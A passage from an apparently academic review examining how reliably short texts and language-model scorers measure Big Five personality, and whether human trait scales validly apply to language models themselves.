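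If scores follow a bell curve, an average error of 10 percentile points corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.8. The Spearman-Brown calculation gave about 0.9 for texts of that length. Haber used a different scoring method and other kinds of writing, so the two figures need not match, but the lower figure is consistent with the calculation overestimating reliability.

Arnoux, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *25 Tweets to Know You*, tested how accurately tweets predict questionnaire scores. They recruited 1,323 Twitter users, each with at least 200 tweets of their own, and had them fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They trained three scoring methods on most of the users, using all of those users' tweets. For each remaining user, they drew 20 random subsets of tweets at each size tested, from 10 to 200 tweets, and scored each subset.

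One method used LIWC categories. Another, modelled on work by Schwartz and colleagues, used the most frequent words and two- and three-word phrases. The new method represented each word as an embedding of 200 numbers, averaged the embeddings across the sample, and fed the average into a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that bases its prediction on people with similar averages.

With 25 tweets, or about 375 words, the new method was as accurate as the phrase method with 200 tweets. The new method uses embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They were trained on a separate collection of two billion tweets, and words used in similar ways have similar numbers. If a short sample contains "stoked", which may be missing from the training users' tweets, the program can use what it learned about "excited", because the two words have similar numbers. The embeddings covered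 92% of the words in the users' tweets, compared with 62% for LIWC. The phrase method covered half of the single words and only 7% of the three-word sequences.

The phrase method lost the most accuracy when samples were short. It beat the LIWC categories with plenty of text, but the categories did better below about 75 tweets (roughly 1,125 words). A category pools many words, so even a short sample usually contains a few of them, whereas most three-word phrases never appear. Arnoux and colleagues also found that the categories did better than phrases among 55 other users, who had only 28 tweets on average. The new method's average error was 11% smaller than the LIWC method's and 25% smaller than the phrase method's.

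The scores were still inaccurate. With all of a user's tweets, the new method's average correlation with the questionnaires was 0.33, and the phrase method's was about 0.26. The new method matched the phrase method with an eighth of the text, so its correlation was then about 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. The subsets were also random draws from a user's whole history, and Haber's results suggest that 25 consecutive tweets would do worse.

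### Finding a link takes less text than scoring a person

Eichstaedt and colleagues measured how much text researchers need to discover which words go with which traits. They drew random groups of 150, 1,000 and 5,000 Facebook users, analysed different amounts of each user's most recent text, and counted the links that remained significant after a correction for chance findings. As a rough mark of an informative result, they took 10 LIWC categories, 100 topics, or 200 words and phrases. The table gives the number of words per user that it took, on average across the five traits, to reach each mark:

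| Users | 10 LIWC categories | 100 topics | 200 words and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | about 4,000 | not reached |
| 5,000 | about 170 | about 300 | 1,000 to 4,000 |

Eichstaedt and colleagues found no significant links to personality with 150 users, however much each person had written. But 20 to 40 words from each of 5,000 users were enough to link age and gender to LIWC categories and topics.

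The bottom row does not show that 170 words are enough to score someone. Suppose a word category correlates with a trait at 0.10 given unlimited text, and its reliability in short texts is 0.3. The observed correlation in short texts is then 0.10 × √0.3, or about 0.055. With 5,000 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.014, so this correlation is easy to detect. With 150 people, the standard error is about 0.08, and even the full 0.10 would be hard to tell from chance.

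The 5,000 users contribute 850,000 words between them. A single writer contributes 170, and the Spearman-Brown calculation gives these a reliability of just 0.28.

### Why an average profile can mean missing evidence

Suppose a program gives a writer 4.6 for agreeableness on the basis of 200 words, in a group whose average is 3.7. Some people who score this high really do write agreeably most of the time. Others had a good day or happened to be thanking someone, and their next 200 words will score lower. The best guess about the writer's true score therefore lies between 4.6 and the average, an adjustment known as shrinkage. The usual formula comes from the psychologist Truman Kelley:

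estimate = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

At 200 words the reliability is 0.32, so the estimate is 0.32 × 4.6 + 0.68 × 3.7, or about 3.99. If the same 4.6 came from 3,000 words, the estimate would be 4.49. With no text, the reliability is zero and every estimate is 3.7.

Shrinkage reduces error on average, but Van der Ark and colleagues note that it usually helps people whose true scores are near the average, while the raw score is more accurate for people with extreme true scores. For example, an exceptionally agreeable person who leaves only a short text will look fairly ordinary after shrinkage.

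Leaving the score unadjusted also has a drawback. Schmukle (2025), in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing*, simulated a million people answering a ten-item questionnaire and drew the conventional 95% interval around each raw score. At a reliability of 0.30, close to that of an estimate from 200 words, the intervals for people who scored two standard deviations from the average contained the true score only 81% of the time.

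Schmukle also warns against judging adjusted scores by the standard deviation of the raw scores, because true scores vary less than observed ones. On a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a raw score of 70 shrinks to 60 when the reliability is 0.50. The true scores have a standard deviation of 7.1, so 60 is 1.4 standard deviations above average rather than one. He recommends converting the result back to the original scale, which gives 64.

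Ridge regression, which Park and colleagues used, also pulls predictions towards the average. But they fitted its weights to people who had written thousands of words, so the pull is too weak for a 200-word text.

A writer could receive a near-average score of 3.7 for 10,000 words that are neither especially warm nor especially cold, or for 30 words about a train timetable, which contain almost no evidence either way. Only the width of the interval around the score distinguishes the two cases.

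Using a language model as the scorer can similarly hide a lack of evidence. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the posts of 125 Facebook users, typically about 870 words per user, and had the models fill in the BFI-2 as each user would. They then repeated the test without the posts. For openness, the small model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 points on the 1-to-5 scale with the posts and 0.47 without them. Its default answers happened to be close to the scores of this group, whose median openness was high, at 4.25.

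Such averages hide large errors for unusual people. When GPT-4 read the posts and answered one question at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50 points, but the error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. As Di Cursi and colleagues supplied more of each user's posts, GPT-4's error stayed fairly stable and the smaller models' errors fluctuated. Anyone who gets an unremarkable profile from this kind of scorer can check it by asking for a profile with no text and seeing whether the answer changes.

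## How accurately language models score personality from short texts

Park and colleagues trained their scoring program on the posts and questionnaires of more than 66,000 people. A researcher can now skip that training by asking a language model to score a text on each of the Big Five traits. The third premise is that the model scores the text accurately.

### How zero-shot scoring works

A zero-shot scorer gets only a text and an instruction. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) told four models to "predict the person's personality traits based on the Big Five model" and to score each trait from 1.0 to 5.0. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model first summarises the emotional tone, points out relevant cues and justifies its scores. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative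 AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had models answer personality questions the way each speaker would.

A language model may need less text than a word-counting program to score personality because it can use what a sentence implies. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, give the example "I keep doing things I'm supposed to enjoy, but nothing lands anymore". The sentence describes a loss of pleasure, a symptom of depression, without naming it. A program that counts emotion words might find only "enjoy" and score the sentence as positive. What a sentence implies also depends on context, since "I felt stressed" is weak evidence of neuroticism from someone waiting for an important job interview but stronger evidence from someone facing a minor hassle.

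When a text lacks evidence of the writer's personality, a model may give default answers, as Gemma seemed to do in the tests by Di Cursi and colleagues. Early zero-shot scores also did not beat those from trained programs. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the latest 200 posts of each of 1,000 Facebook users, or about 3,400 words per person. The models' scores correlated with a 100-item questionnaire at 0.29 on average. Park and colleagues' program reached 0.41 among Facebook users who had answered 100 items.

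### Two studies with different answers

Wright and colleagues used two kinds of speech. Some people said aloud whatever was on their mind. Others recorded a video diary of about a minute each day, describing the day's most significant event, who was there, and how they behaved and felt. Ringwald and colleagues, who later used the same diaries to assess mental health, reported 108 diarists with about 15 entries each. Entries averaged 120 words, so each person supplied about 1,800 words.

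*Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.415 between the scores for the streams of thought and people's own questionnaire scores. This is slightly higher than Park and colleagues' average of 0.38, and the scoring required no training on rated examples.

Wright and colleagues describe their results as comparable to or better than established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. They took that benchmark from other research. Nobody asked the participants' friends or families for ratings, as the University of Michigan acknowledges in its press release about the study, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*. A correlation of 0.415 is near the bottom of the usual range of 0.40 to 0.60 for agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person well.

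The samples were also small. The release mentions just over 160 people in total, so the streams of thought probably came from little more than 50. With 55 people, the 95% range around a single correlation of 0.415 runs from about 0.17 to 0.61. (An average over five traits is somewhat more precise.)

Averaging the scores of all seven models gave the best results. Suppose each model's scores correlate at 0.35 with the questionnaire and at 0.65 with the other models' scores. The average of seven would correlate with the questionnaire at 0.42. Adding more models of the same kind could raise this only to 0.43, because the models share some errors.

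Zhu and colleagues found much weaker agreement in a larger sample. They used interviews with 518 American adults, who spoke about 2,955 words each on average and filled in the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two statements per trait. (The repeat-run figures in the previous section, from *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, come from an earlier version of this study.)

| | Wright and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
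|---|---|---|
| People | just over 160, in two samples | 518 |
| Text | streams of thought, or about 15 short diary entries | one interview |
| Scorers | seven models, averaged | four models, each on its own |
| Correlation with self-report | 0.415 for streams of thought | −0.11 to 0.25, depending on model and trait |

The highest correlation in the interview study was 0.27, for the statement "tends to be lazy". For extraversion, three of the four models had slightly negative correlations. Chain-of-thought prompting did not consistently improve the results.

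The models also gave far too many high scores. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they gave nearly 300 more than the questionnaires did. Similarly, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* found that its more detailed prompts made models more likely to report that a trait was present.

Errors this large make individual scores useless. GPT-4.1 mini, the most accurate of the four models on most traits, missed people's agreeableness scores by 1.47 points on average. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same 518 people, reports a mean agreeableness score of 2.63 with a standard deviation of 1.13. Giving everyone a score of 2.63 would therefore have produced an average error of at most 1.13 points.

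An average of 2.63 is surprisingly low compared with the 3.68 average in Soto and John's internet sample. The participants may have been unusual, because many were firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis or people recovering from an injury. Two statements may also measure the trait poorly, or someone may have incorrectly reversed the scores for the negative statements. If the questionnaire scores are too low, the models overestimated people's scores less than it appears.

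### What could explain the gap

The way the text was prepared explains little of the gap. In the 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "I", "was" and "not"), which turns "I was not angry with her" into "angry". This could easily ruin a method that depends on context. But GPT-5 mini did no better in the follow-up, which kept the transcripts in conversational form and included the interviewer's questions. Its correlations were 0.16 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness, and between −0.09 and −0.03 for the other traits.

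The BFI-10 is a short questionnaire with two statements for each trait. The reliability of its scores, estimated from how well the two statements agreed, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. A scorer that would correlate at 0.415 with an error-free questionnaire would correlate with these scores at only about 0.27 for openness and 0.35 for conscientiousness. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.02 and 0.25, so the short questionnaire may account for much of the shortfall in conscientiousness, but not in openness.

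The interview study used small or mid-sized models to score personality and reported each model's results separately. Averaging their scores would still have given a nearly useless measure, because each model's scores correlated with the questionnaire at only about 0.04.

Further training, or fine-tuning, made a much bigger difference. In the follow-up, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on about 80% of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. For the remaining people, its better run reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but −0.14 for openness. This suggests the interviews contained information that the zero-shot scorers had missed.

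A correlation of 0.72 is suspiciously high for a two-statement scale. The 518 people came from five studies, and a firefighter's interview is easy to distinguish from a first-year student's. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, the fine-tuned model could have learned to recognise the group and predict its average. Testing the model within each group would show how much of the correlation remains without those differences.

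The interviewers first asked each person to list everything they had done the day before. Depending on the group, they then asked about a difficult situation such as an illness or a dangerous job, how the person was coping, and recent good and bad events. The answers reflect what had happened to people as well as what they are usually like.

One student described a week of sorority recruitment, full of parties and new friends. GPT-5 mini scored her 4.5 for extraversion and 4.0 for agreeableness, while her own answers gave 2.0 for both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models tend to mistake a passing state for a lasting trait. Fifteen diary entries from different days would reduce the effect of one unusual week, which a single interview cannot do. But the 0.415 comes from the streams of thought, so averaging over days is not the whole explanation. Letting people choose their own subject may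 matter more, as it does for Facebook posts.

Differences in what people talked about remain the most plausible main cause of the gap, with the short questionnaire adding to it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to collect both kinds of speech from the same people, give them a long questionnaire, and use the same scorers throughout.

### A scorer can agree with itself and still be wrong

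Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini score 50 of the interviews three times, shuffling the order of the segments. They measured the agreement with intraclass correlations. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated, and it equals 1 when every run gives each person the same score. They used the same measure to compare the scores of three different models for the same people. *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the figures for each trait:

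| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini with itself, three runs | Three different models | GPT-4.1 mini with self-report (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

For extraversion, the model gave almost the same scores on every run, but those scores were almost unrelated to how people described themselves. The model can repeat the same error because every run starts from the same text. If a student writes about parties and the first run overrates her extraversion as a result, a second run is likely to overrate it too.

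Agreement between different models is weak evidence that their scores are accurate. The three models agreed most on neuroticism, yet none of their neuroticism scores had a meaningful positive correlation with the questionnaires. The models probably make the same mistakes because they learned similar associations from similar training text. With chain-of-thought prompting, agreement between the models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34, but their accuracy was poor with or without it.

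### 100 words, 1,000 words and whole interviews

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the first 100 words of each interview, the first 1,000 words, or the full transcript. With 100 words, most correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaires were below 0.06, and the one for extraversion was negative. Correlations were highest for every trait with 1,000 words, and the largest was 0.22, for agreeableness. The full transcripts gave lower correlations than 1,000 words and larger errors for several traits.

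The weak result for 100 words fits the calculations for counting methods, although the short samples differed in topic as well as length. The interviews opened with the question about the previous day, so the first 100 words usually covered getting up, breakfast and the drive to work. A hundred words about a quarrel might have produced more accurate scores.

It is less clear that 1,000 words are better than 3,000. In this comparison, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.21 at 1,000 words, but the same model reached 0.25 in the study's main analysis, which used the full interviews. That difference is about as large as the supposed benefit of stopping at 1,000 words. Still, the extra 2,000 words did not help much.

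### Better questions and trained scorers

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared generic writing prompts with prompts designed to bring out a particular trait. The trait-specific prompts produced scores that agreed better with self-reports because people's answers contained more passages relevant to the trait. For example, asking people about a time when someone let them down gives them more room to show forgiveness or resentment than asking about a typical day.

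Chawota and colleagues compared several scoring methods and found that all showed some validity, with fine-tuned language models doing best and zero-shot ones worst. Wigler and colleagues report that the study included 904 people and that the fine-tuned model's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.53.

Chawota and colleagues also trained their programs to predict ratings of the written answers themselves, and the predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.83 on average. A trained program can therefore judge quite accurately how agreeable a text sounds. Inferring how agreeable the writer is from the text loses more accuracy, because agreeable people sometimes write disagreeable answers and vice versa.

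Some evidence suggests that texts can be scored for personality even when the questions weren't designed to assess it. *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) used language models and trained programs to score the personalities of 133 people from transcripts of their conversations with a chatbot about career interests. The scores were about as reliable and valid as scores from conversations designed to assess personality. One possible reason is that career interests are closely related to personality, since people explain what they enjoy and what they dislike. A question about food storage gives a respondent much less opportunity to reveal personality. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of conversation.

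### When a model scores model-written text

All these studies tested scorers on human speech or writing. A chatbot and the model scoring its text have learned from similar data, and developers have trained both to be helpful and polite, so the scorer may treat their shared style as normal or admirable.

Research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output, gives some reason for concern, but it deals with judgments of quality rather than personality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that early experiments confused bias with good judgment, because a model that writes better answers than a weaker rival is right to prefer its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models just favour familiar text. Some preference for their own answers remained even among the texts that the judging model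 found most predictable. This preference was clear for programming tasks and very small for health questions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models had no detectable preference for their own writing over other models' writing, but shared a preference for model-written text in general. If that result carries over to personality, choosing a scorer from a different company would not remove the bias.

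Wigler and colleagues gave language models the questionnaire profiles of 290 real people and had the models write a life story of about 8,000 words in each person's voice. Other models scored the stories without seeing the profiles. The profiles used the HEXACO, a six-trait relative of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. The recovered scores correlated with the originals at 0.75, far above the results for zero-shot scoring of human speech. But unlike people telling their own stories, the writing models had detailed descriptions of the personality to portray. The result shows that models can recognise a personality that another model was instructed to portray.

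Stories written without a profile are closer to ordinary chatbot answers. A scoring model gave the stories of three such writers between 4.4 and 4.8 for honesty-humility, compared with a human average of 3.43, and between 4.3 and 4.7 for openness, compared with 3.69. These scores could reflect the stories, the scorer's bias, or both. Two scorers had nearly identical patterns of bias across the study (*r* = 0.994), so scoring the stories with another model would not have revealed the bias.

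Human raters can provide a more independent check. Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 chatbots. Three language models rated the answers, each skipping those from its own developer's chatbots, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. They rated five traits designed for chatbots, such as guardedness and verbosity, instead of the Big Five. When averaged for each chatbot, the human and model ratings correlated at 0.51, and the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

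For at least one trait, verbosity, the model raters relied more on surface features than people did. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People apparently distinguished more between long answers and long-winded ones. Model raters also agreed better than people did with the chatbots' descriptions of themselves as responsive (0.53 compared with 0.18). This difference only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests that models may share a concept of a good assistant that human readers do not fully recognise in the answers.

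Human ratings are noisy too. Each chatbot's average typically came from 37 ratings, yet the reliability of these averages was only 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the trait. Some of the disagreement between people and models therefore comes from noise in the human ratings, and one person's rating of five answers would be a weak check on a model's score.

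## Whether a language model can be the subject of a human trait scale

The fourth premise is that a scale psychologists built for people also applies to a language model. This could be false even if a scorer rated every text perfectly. A person's score on a personality test clearly belongs to that person, but a chatbot's score could belong to the weights (the model's parameters), to the weights together with a system prompt, or to the character that the text portrays.

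### Weights, prompt or character

Suppose a company runs the same weights under two system prompts, using one to cast the model as a cheerful tutor and the other as a curt auditor. Raters give the tutor's answers 4.6 for agreeableness and the auditor's 2.4.

If the subject is the weights, the two scores are two observations of one subject, like a person's manner at a party and at a tax hearing. The average of 3.5 describes neither role, and it would change if the company added a third prompt. The weights instead have a set of tendencies, one for each prompt the model might receive.

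If the subject is the weights plus the system prompt, the same weights under two different prompts are two subjects, and each can have a stable score. This definition suits a parent who wants to know what a tutoring app is like. But the score applies only to the app, and only until the company rewrites the prompt. Anyone who used the same weights for another purpose would learn little from it.

If the subject is the character the model plays, the tutor's agreeableness score of 4.6 is like the agreeableness of a character in a novel. Another company's model could play the same tutor and get the same score, which would show only that both models can play the part. Characters also have no behaviour outside the text, so if the tutor snaps at a pupil after twenty insults, a reader can't tell whether the tutor has a temper or the model has dropped the role.

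Five transcripts from a chatbot's public website are most directly evidence about the weights with that site's system prompt. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) similarly treats each of 56 models as one respondent in its default state, because default behaviour matters most for actual use, but it describes the question of what counts as an individual model as open. A person who teaches and keeps accounts can also be cheerful in one job and curt in the other, but has the same memory and body in both. A chatbot tutor and a chatbot auditor that run on the same weights may share nothing else.

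### Traits as distributions of behaviour

People's inconsistency once led psychologists to doubt human traits too. Since the 1920s, researchers had expected people to keep roughly the same rank order across situations, so that the most conscientious child in arithmetic would also be among the most conscientious on the playground. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and found that the correlations between situations were above zero but typically low. He concluded that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

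Seymour Epstein and others replied that single acts are the wrong unit. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* describes their strategy as averaging a person's behaviour over many situations to estimate an overall "true score" (Mischel and Shoda, 1995). If behaviour in single situations correlates above zero, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a high correlation between two averages that each cover enough situations.

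*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (Fleeson, 2001) defines a disposition as a distribution of behaviour across situations and a trait score as the average of that distribution. This definition accommodates both sides. In three studies, participants repeatedly recorded their behaviour over two to three weeks of everyday life. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait, yet the centre of each person's distribution was almost perfectly stable. The amount each person varied was also stable.

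*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that between 18% and 33% of the variation in momentary Big Five behaviour lies between people, and the rest within them. At 25%, a single moment has a reliability of 0.25, which is poor. The average of 20 comparable moments has a reliability of

20 × 0.25 / (1 + 19 × 0.25) ≈ 0.87

Mischel was therefore right about single acts, and Epstein about averages.

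Mischel and Shoda accept that averaging works but object to what it discards. They compare it to knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles, which is true and useful but does not predict tomorrow's weather. At a six-week summer camp, researchers observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. They recorded how each child behaved when another child teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They then subtracted what was normal for each of these five situations. If the remaining variation were noise, a child's pattern in one half of the data would not match the pattern in the other half.

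Child 9's two patterns of verbal aggression correlated at 0.89, and Child 28's at 0.49. Child 9 was far more aggressive than other children when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. A single aggression score for each child would miss these "if... then..." patterns.

Much of this carries over to a language model. Anyone can collect its answers to many prompts, rate them, and report the average and spread of the ratings. Averaging reduces noise in the same way. A model could also have stable if-then patterns, such as being warm to a grieving user and stiff with one who asks about medication doses.

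An ordinary week gives a natural sample of a person's situations, partly because people choose where they go and whom they meet. A model has no equivalent sample, because users and operators choose its situations. If 90% of the company's traffic goes to the tutor, which scores 4.6, and the rest goes to the deployment that scores 2.4, the average agreeableness of the weights is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 4.38. If the traffic is evenly split, it is 3.5. The weights are the same in both cases, so an average for "the model" means little without knowing which prompts it covers.

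*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) divides a trait into a descriptive part, the distribution of a person's behavior, thoughts and feelings, and an explanatory part, the social and cognitive mechanisms that produce that distribution. A distribution of transcripts describes how a model responds, but it does not show that the mechanisms behind the model's courteous answers resemble those behind a person's.

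### When the same score means different things

Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance, which means that a test's items measure the same thing in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) describes each item with a simple equation. With a term for the item's average level added, it is

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

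An item's loading is how strongly its score depends on the trait, and its intercept is the expected score for someone whose trait level is zero, which here means the average for people. If both are the same for people and models, equal scores indicate equal trait levels. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, also describes a weaker condition called metric invariance, where the loadings match but the intercepts may differ.

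Suppose the average Facebook user writes "thank you" twice per 1,000 words, and each standard deviation of agreeableness adds one more. Suppose also that the average assistant writes it four times because developers trained it to be polite. A program that learned from Facebook would place that assistant two standard deviations above the average person in agreeableness.

If agreeable assistants still thank people more than disagreeable ones do, by the same amount as among humans, only the intercept has changed. The program then overrates every assistant's agreeableness equally but ranks them correctly. If politeness training makes all assistants equally thankful, whether or not they forgive insults or trust what users tell them, the loading of thankfulness on agreeableness is zero, and how often an assistant thanks people can't show whether it is more agreeable than another.

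*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* also points out that invariance is defined only for subjects that have the trait. Giving a model a personality test therefore assumes that the model has a personality in the human sense. When invariance fails, either the model lacks that kind of personality or the test measures something else in models. The models in that study often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", which people very rarely do.

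Humans and language models also differ in the ordinary text they write. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared human writing with the output of seven open-weight models in five registers, or varieties of language tied to a situation: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. Each prompt described the circumstances of a real human text, such as its topic and the people involved. The study counted 67 grammatical features in 600 texts of about 400 tokens from each source.

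They then measured the distance between the two sets of counts, which is zero only when the distributions match. In every register, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. Including up to three human examples in the prompt did not close the gap. With few exceptions, the models used longer words, more adjectives before nouns, and more nouns formed from other words, such as "development" from "develop". In conversation, their language was less personally involved and more informational.

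Nieth and colleagues did not score personality, so their results do not show how large the error in a trait score would be. But several of these habits overlap with the cues that text-based methods use. Schwartz and colleagues found that Facebook users low in openness wrote more shorthand such as "2day". A program that learned this pattern would score an assistant slightly higher in openness simply because its developers trained it to write standard English.

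### Six requirements for a personality trait

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues reviewed whether models' answers to Big Five questionnaires meet the six requirements for a personality trait:

| Requirement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Internal to the subject | Some studies find coherent answers across items and tests | Answers vary with the test format and may only reproduce patterns in the training data |
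| Stable over time | Repeated tests have given similar scores | Another study found limited stability, and retest correlations are often missing |
| Consistent across situations | Little, though a fixed architecture could produce a stable core | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned role and the conversation partner |
| Differs between individuals | Some studies find different profiles | Most models look open, conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism |
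| Predicts behaviour | Assigned personalities affect essays, posts and risk-taking | Self-reported traits do not consistently predict honesty, social bias or flattery |
| Summarises behaviour aptly | None cited | Models often refuse items, and some, such as "I leave my belongings around", do not apply to them |

Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models fully meet none of the six requirements, but the case is stronger for some requirements than for others. There is little evidence either way on stability over time. The finding on situations is also weaker evidence against models than it seems, because people would fail a strict version of that requirement too. A fairer test is whether models keep the same rank order when researchers average each one's behaviour over many prompts.

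What we count as the subject affects how we should read the evidence on whether assigned personalities change behaviour. If a model told to be reckless then takes more risks, the score has predicted the behaviour of the weights with that prompt, or of the character. It does not show how the same weights behave without the instruction.

### Testing 244 models

A later study tested some of these points directly. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, began with content validity, which is whether a questionnaire's items are relevant to what they should measure and to the subjects who answer them. They assessed five Big Five questionnaires. The original items did not reach a sufficient standard for language models, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. (A family is a group of related models,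 usually from one developer.)

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variation in scores, so knowing which model produced a score helps very little in predicting it. Studies of people's momentary behaviour have reported much higher corresponding figures, from 18% to 33%, although the two kinds of study differ too much for an exact comparison.

Four of the five traits were also hard to tell apart. They correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so any two of them shared about 85% or more of their variation, and four of the five scores in a model's profile are nearly the same measurement. In the human questionnaires that Park and colleagues used, the average correlation between traits was 0.19.

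Training base models further to follow instructions shifted their scores towards socially desirable traits, which suggests one reason the traits might move together. A single habit of describing itself as a good assistant could raise a model's scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness and lower its score for neuroticism.

Meyer and colleagues found another problem by comparing 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. About half of its items are reversed. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" a reversed one. On a scale from 1 to 5, they describe a respondent's average answers as

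forward items = trait + bias

reversed items = 6 − trait + bias

A worrier with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. Someone with an average trait level of 3 who leans one point towards agreement averages 4 on both. Across many respondents, real trait differences make the two averages move in opposite directions, while bias makes them move together. If the two averages have correlation ρ, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

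For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so the share of bias was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Some models tended to give high answers and others low ones, so flattery or a general habit of agreeing does not explain the bias. Five models gave the same number for every item.

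Most of the models were open-weight, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On the personality and risk tests that allowed the comparison, the ten proprietary models averaged about half as much bias as the open-weight ones (0.23 compared with 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09). Prior exposure to the tests may also distort answers. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the models it examined had already been exposed to widely used questionnaires.

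These results come from models that answered questionnaires about themselves. A person who rates a chatbot's advice about a landlord never sees it choose a number from 1 to 5, so this bias can't enter the rating directly. But if the scorer is a language model that fills in a questionnaire on the chatbot's behalf, as the models did in the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, the scorer's own preference for high or low numbers can affect the chatbot's profile.

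### Using the scale only as a description

The strongest case for Big Five scores is that they could summarise how a chatbot treats its users, whether or not it has a human-like mind. People call a restaurant friendly without supposing that it has feelings, and the word still helps others decide where to eat. Zierahn and colleagues partly agree, writing that personality tests may provide a standard vocabulary for patterns of interaction, provided that researchers check whether the tests work for this purpose.

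Some recent studies also find that models have recognisable profiles. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models repeated tests in several languages and found stable patterns specific to each model, though models were harder to identify across languages than within one. The study makes no claim about inner personality. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports relatively stable profiles and suggests they may reflect common patterns in language rather than psychological states.

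This reply answers the objection that a chatbot has no inner trait, but recognisable profiles support the reply less than they seem to. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases were also stable within models. A model that always picks high numbers would have a recognisable, repeatable profile even if the profile did not describe how it treats anyone. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' Big Five answers were as internally consistent as people's but almost uncorrelated with the behaviour it tested.

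A descriptive score based on ordinary answers avoids the questionnaire bias, but it still has to describe something definite, such as "These answers, under this system prompt and to these questions, read as 4.6 for agreeableness." Adding that 4.6 is higher than the scores of about nine in ten people brings back the assumption of invariance, because it treats a courteous sentence as equal evidence of agreeableness whether it comes from a trained assistant or a person. Reporting all five traits also requires evidence that raters can tell them apart in chatbot text. If they can't, it would be more honest to report one score for pleasantness than a profile.

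### Why retraining on models is difficult

Repeating the work of Park and colleagues with chatbots in place of Facebook users could teach a program which words mark agreeableness in an assistant, but there are probably too few distinct models to learn from. The original program learned from more than 66,000 people, and Eichstaedt and colleagues found no significant links to personality with only 150. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested are a large collection by current standards, but many are closely related. Nieth and colleagues found that models from the same family tend to write alike, even when they differ greatly in size.

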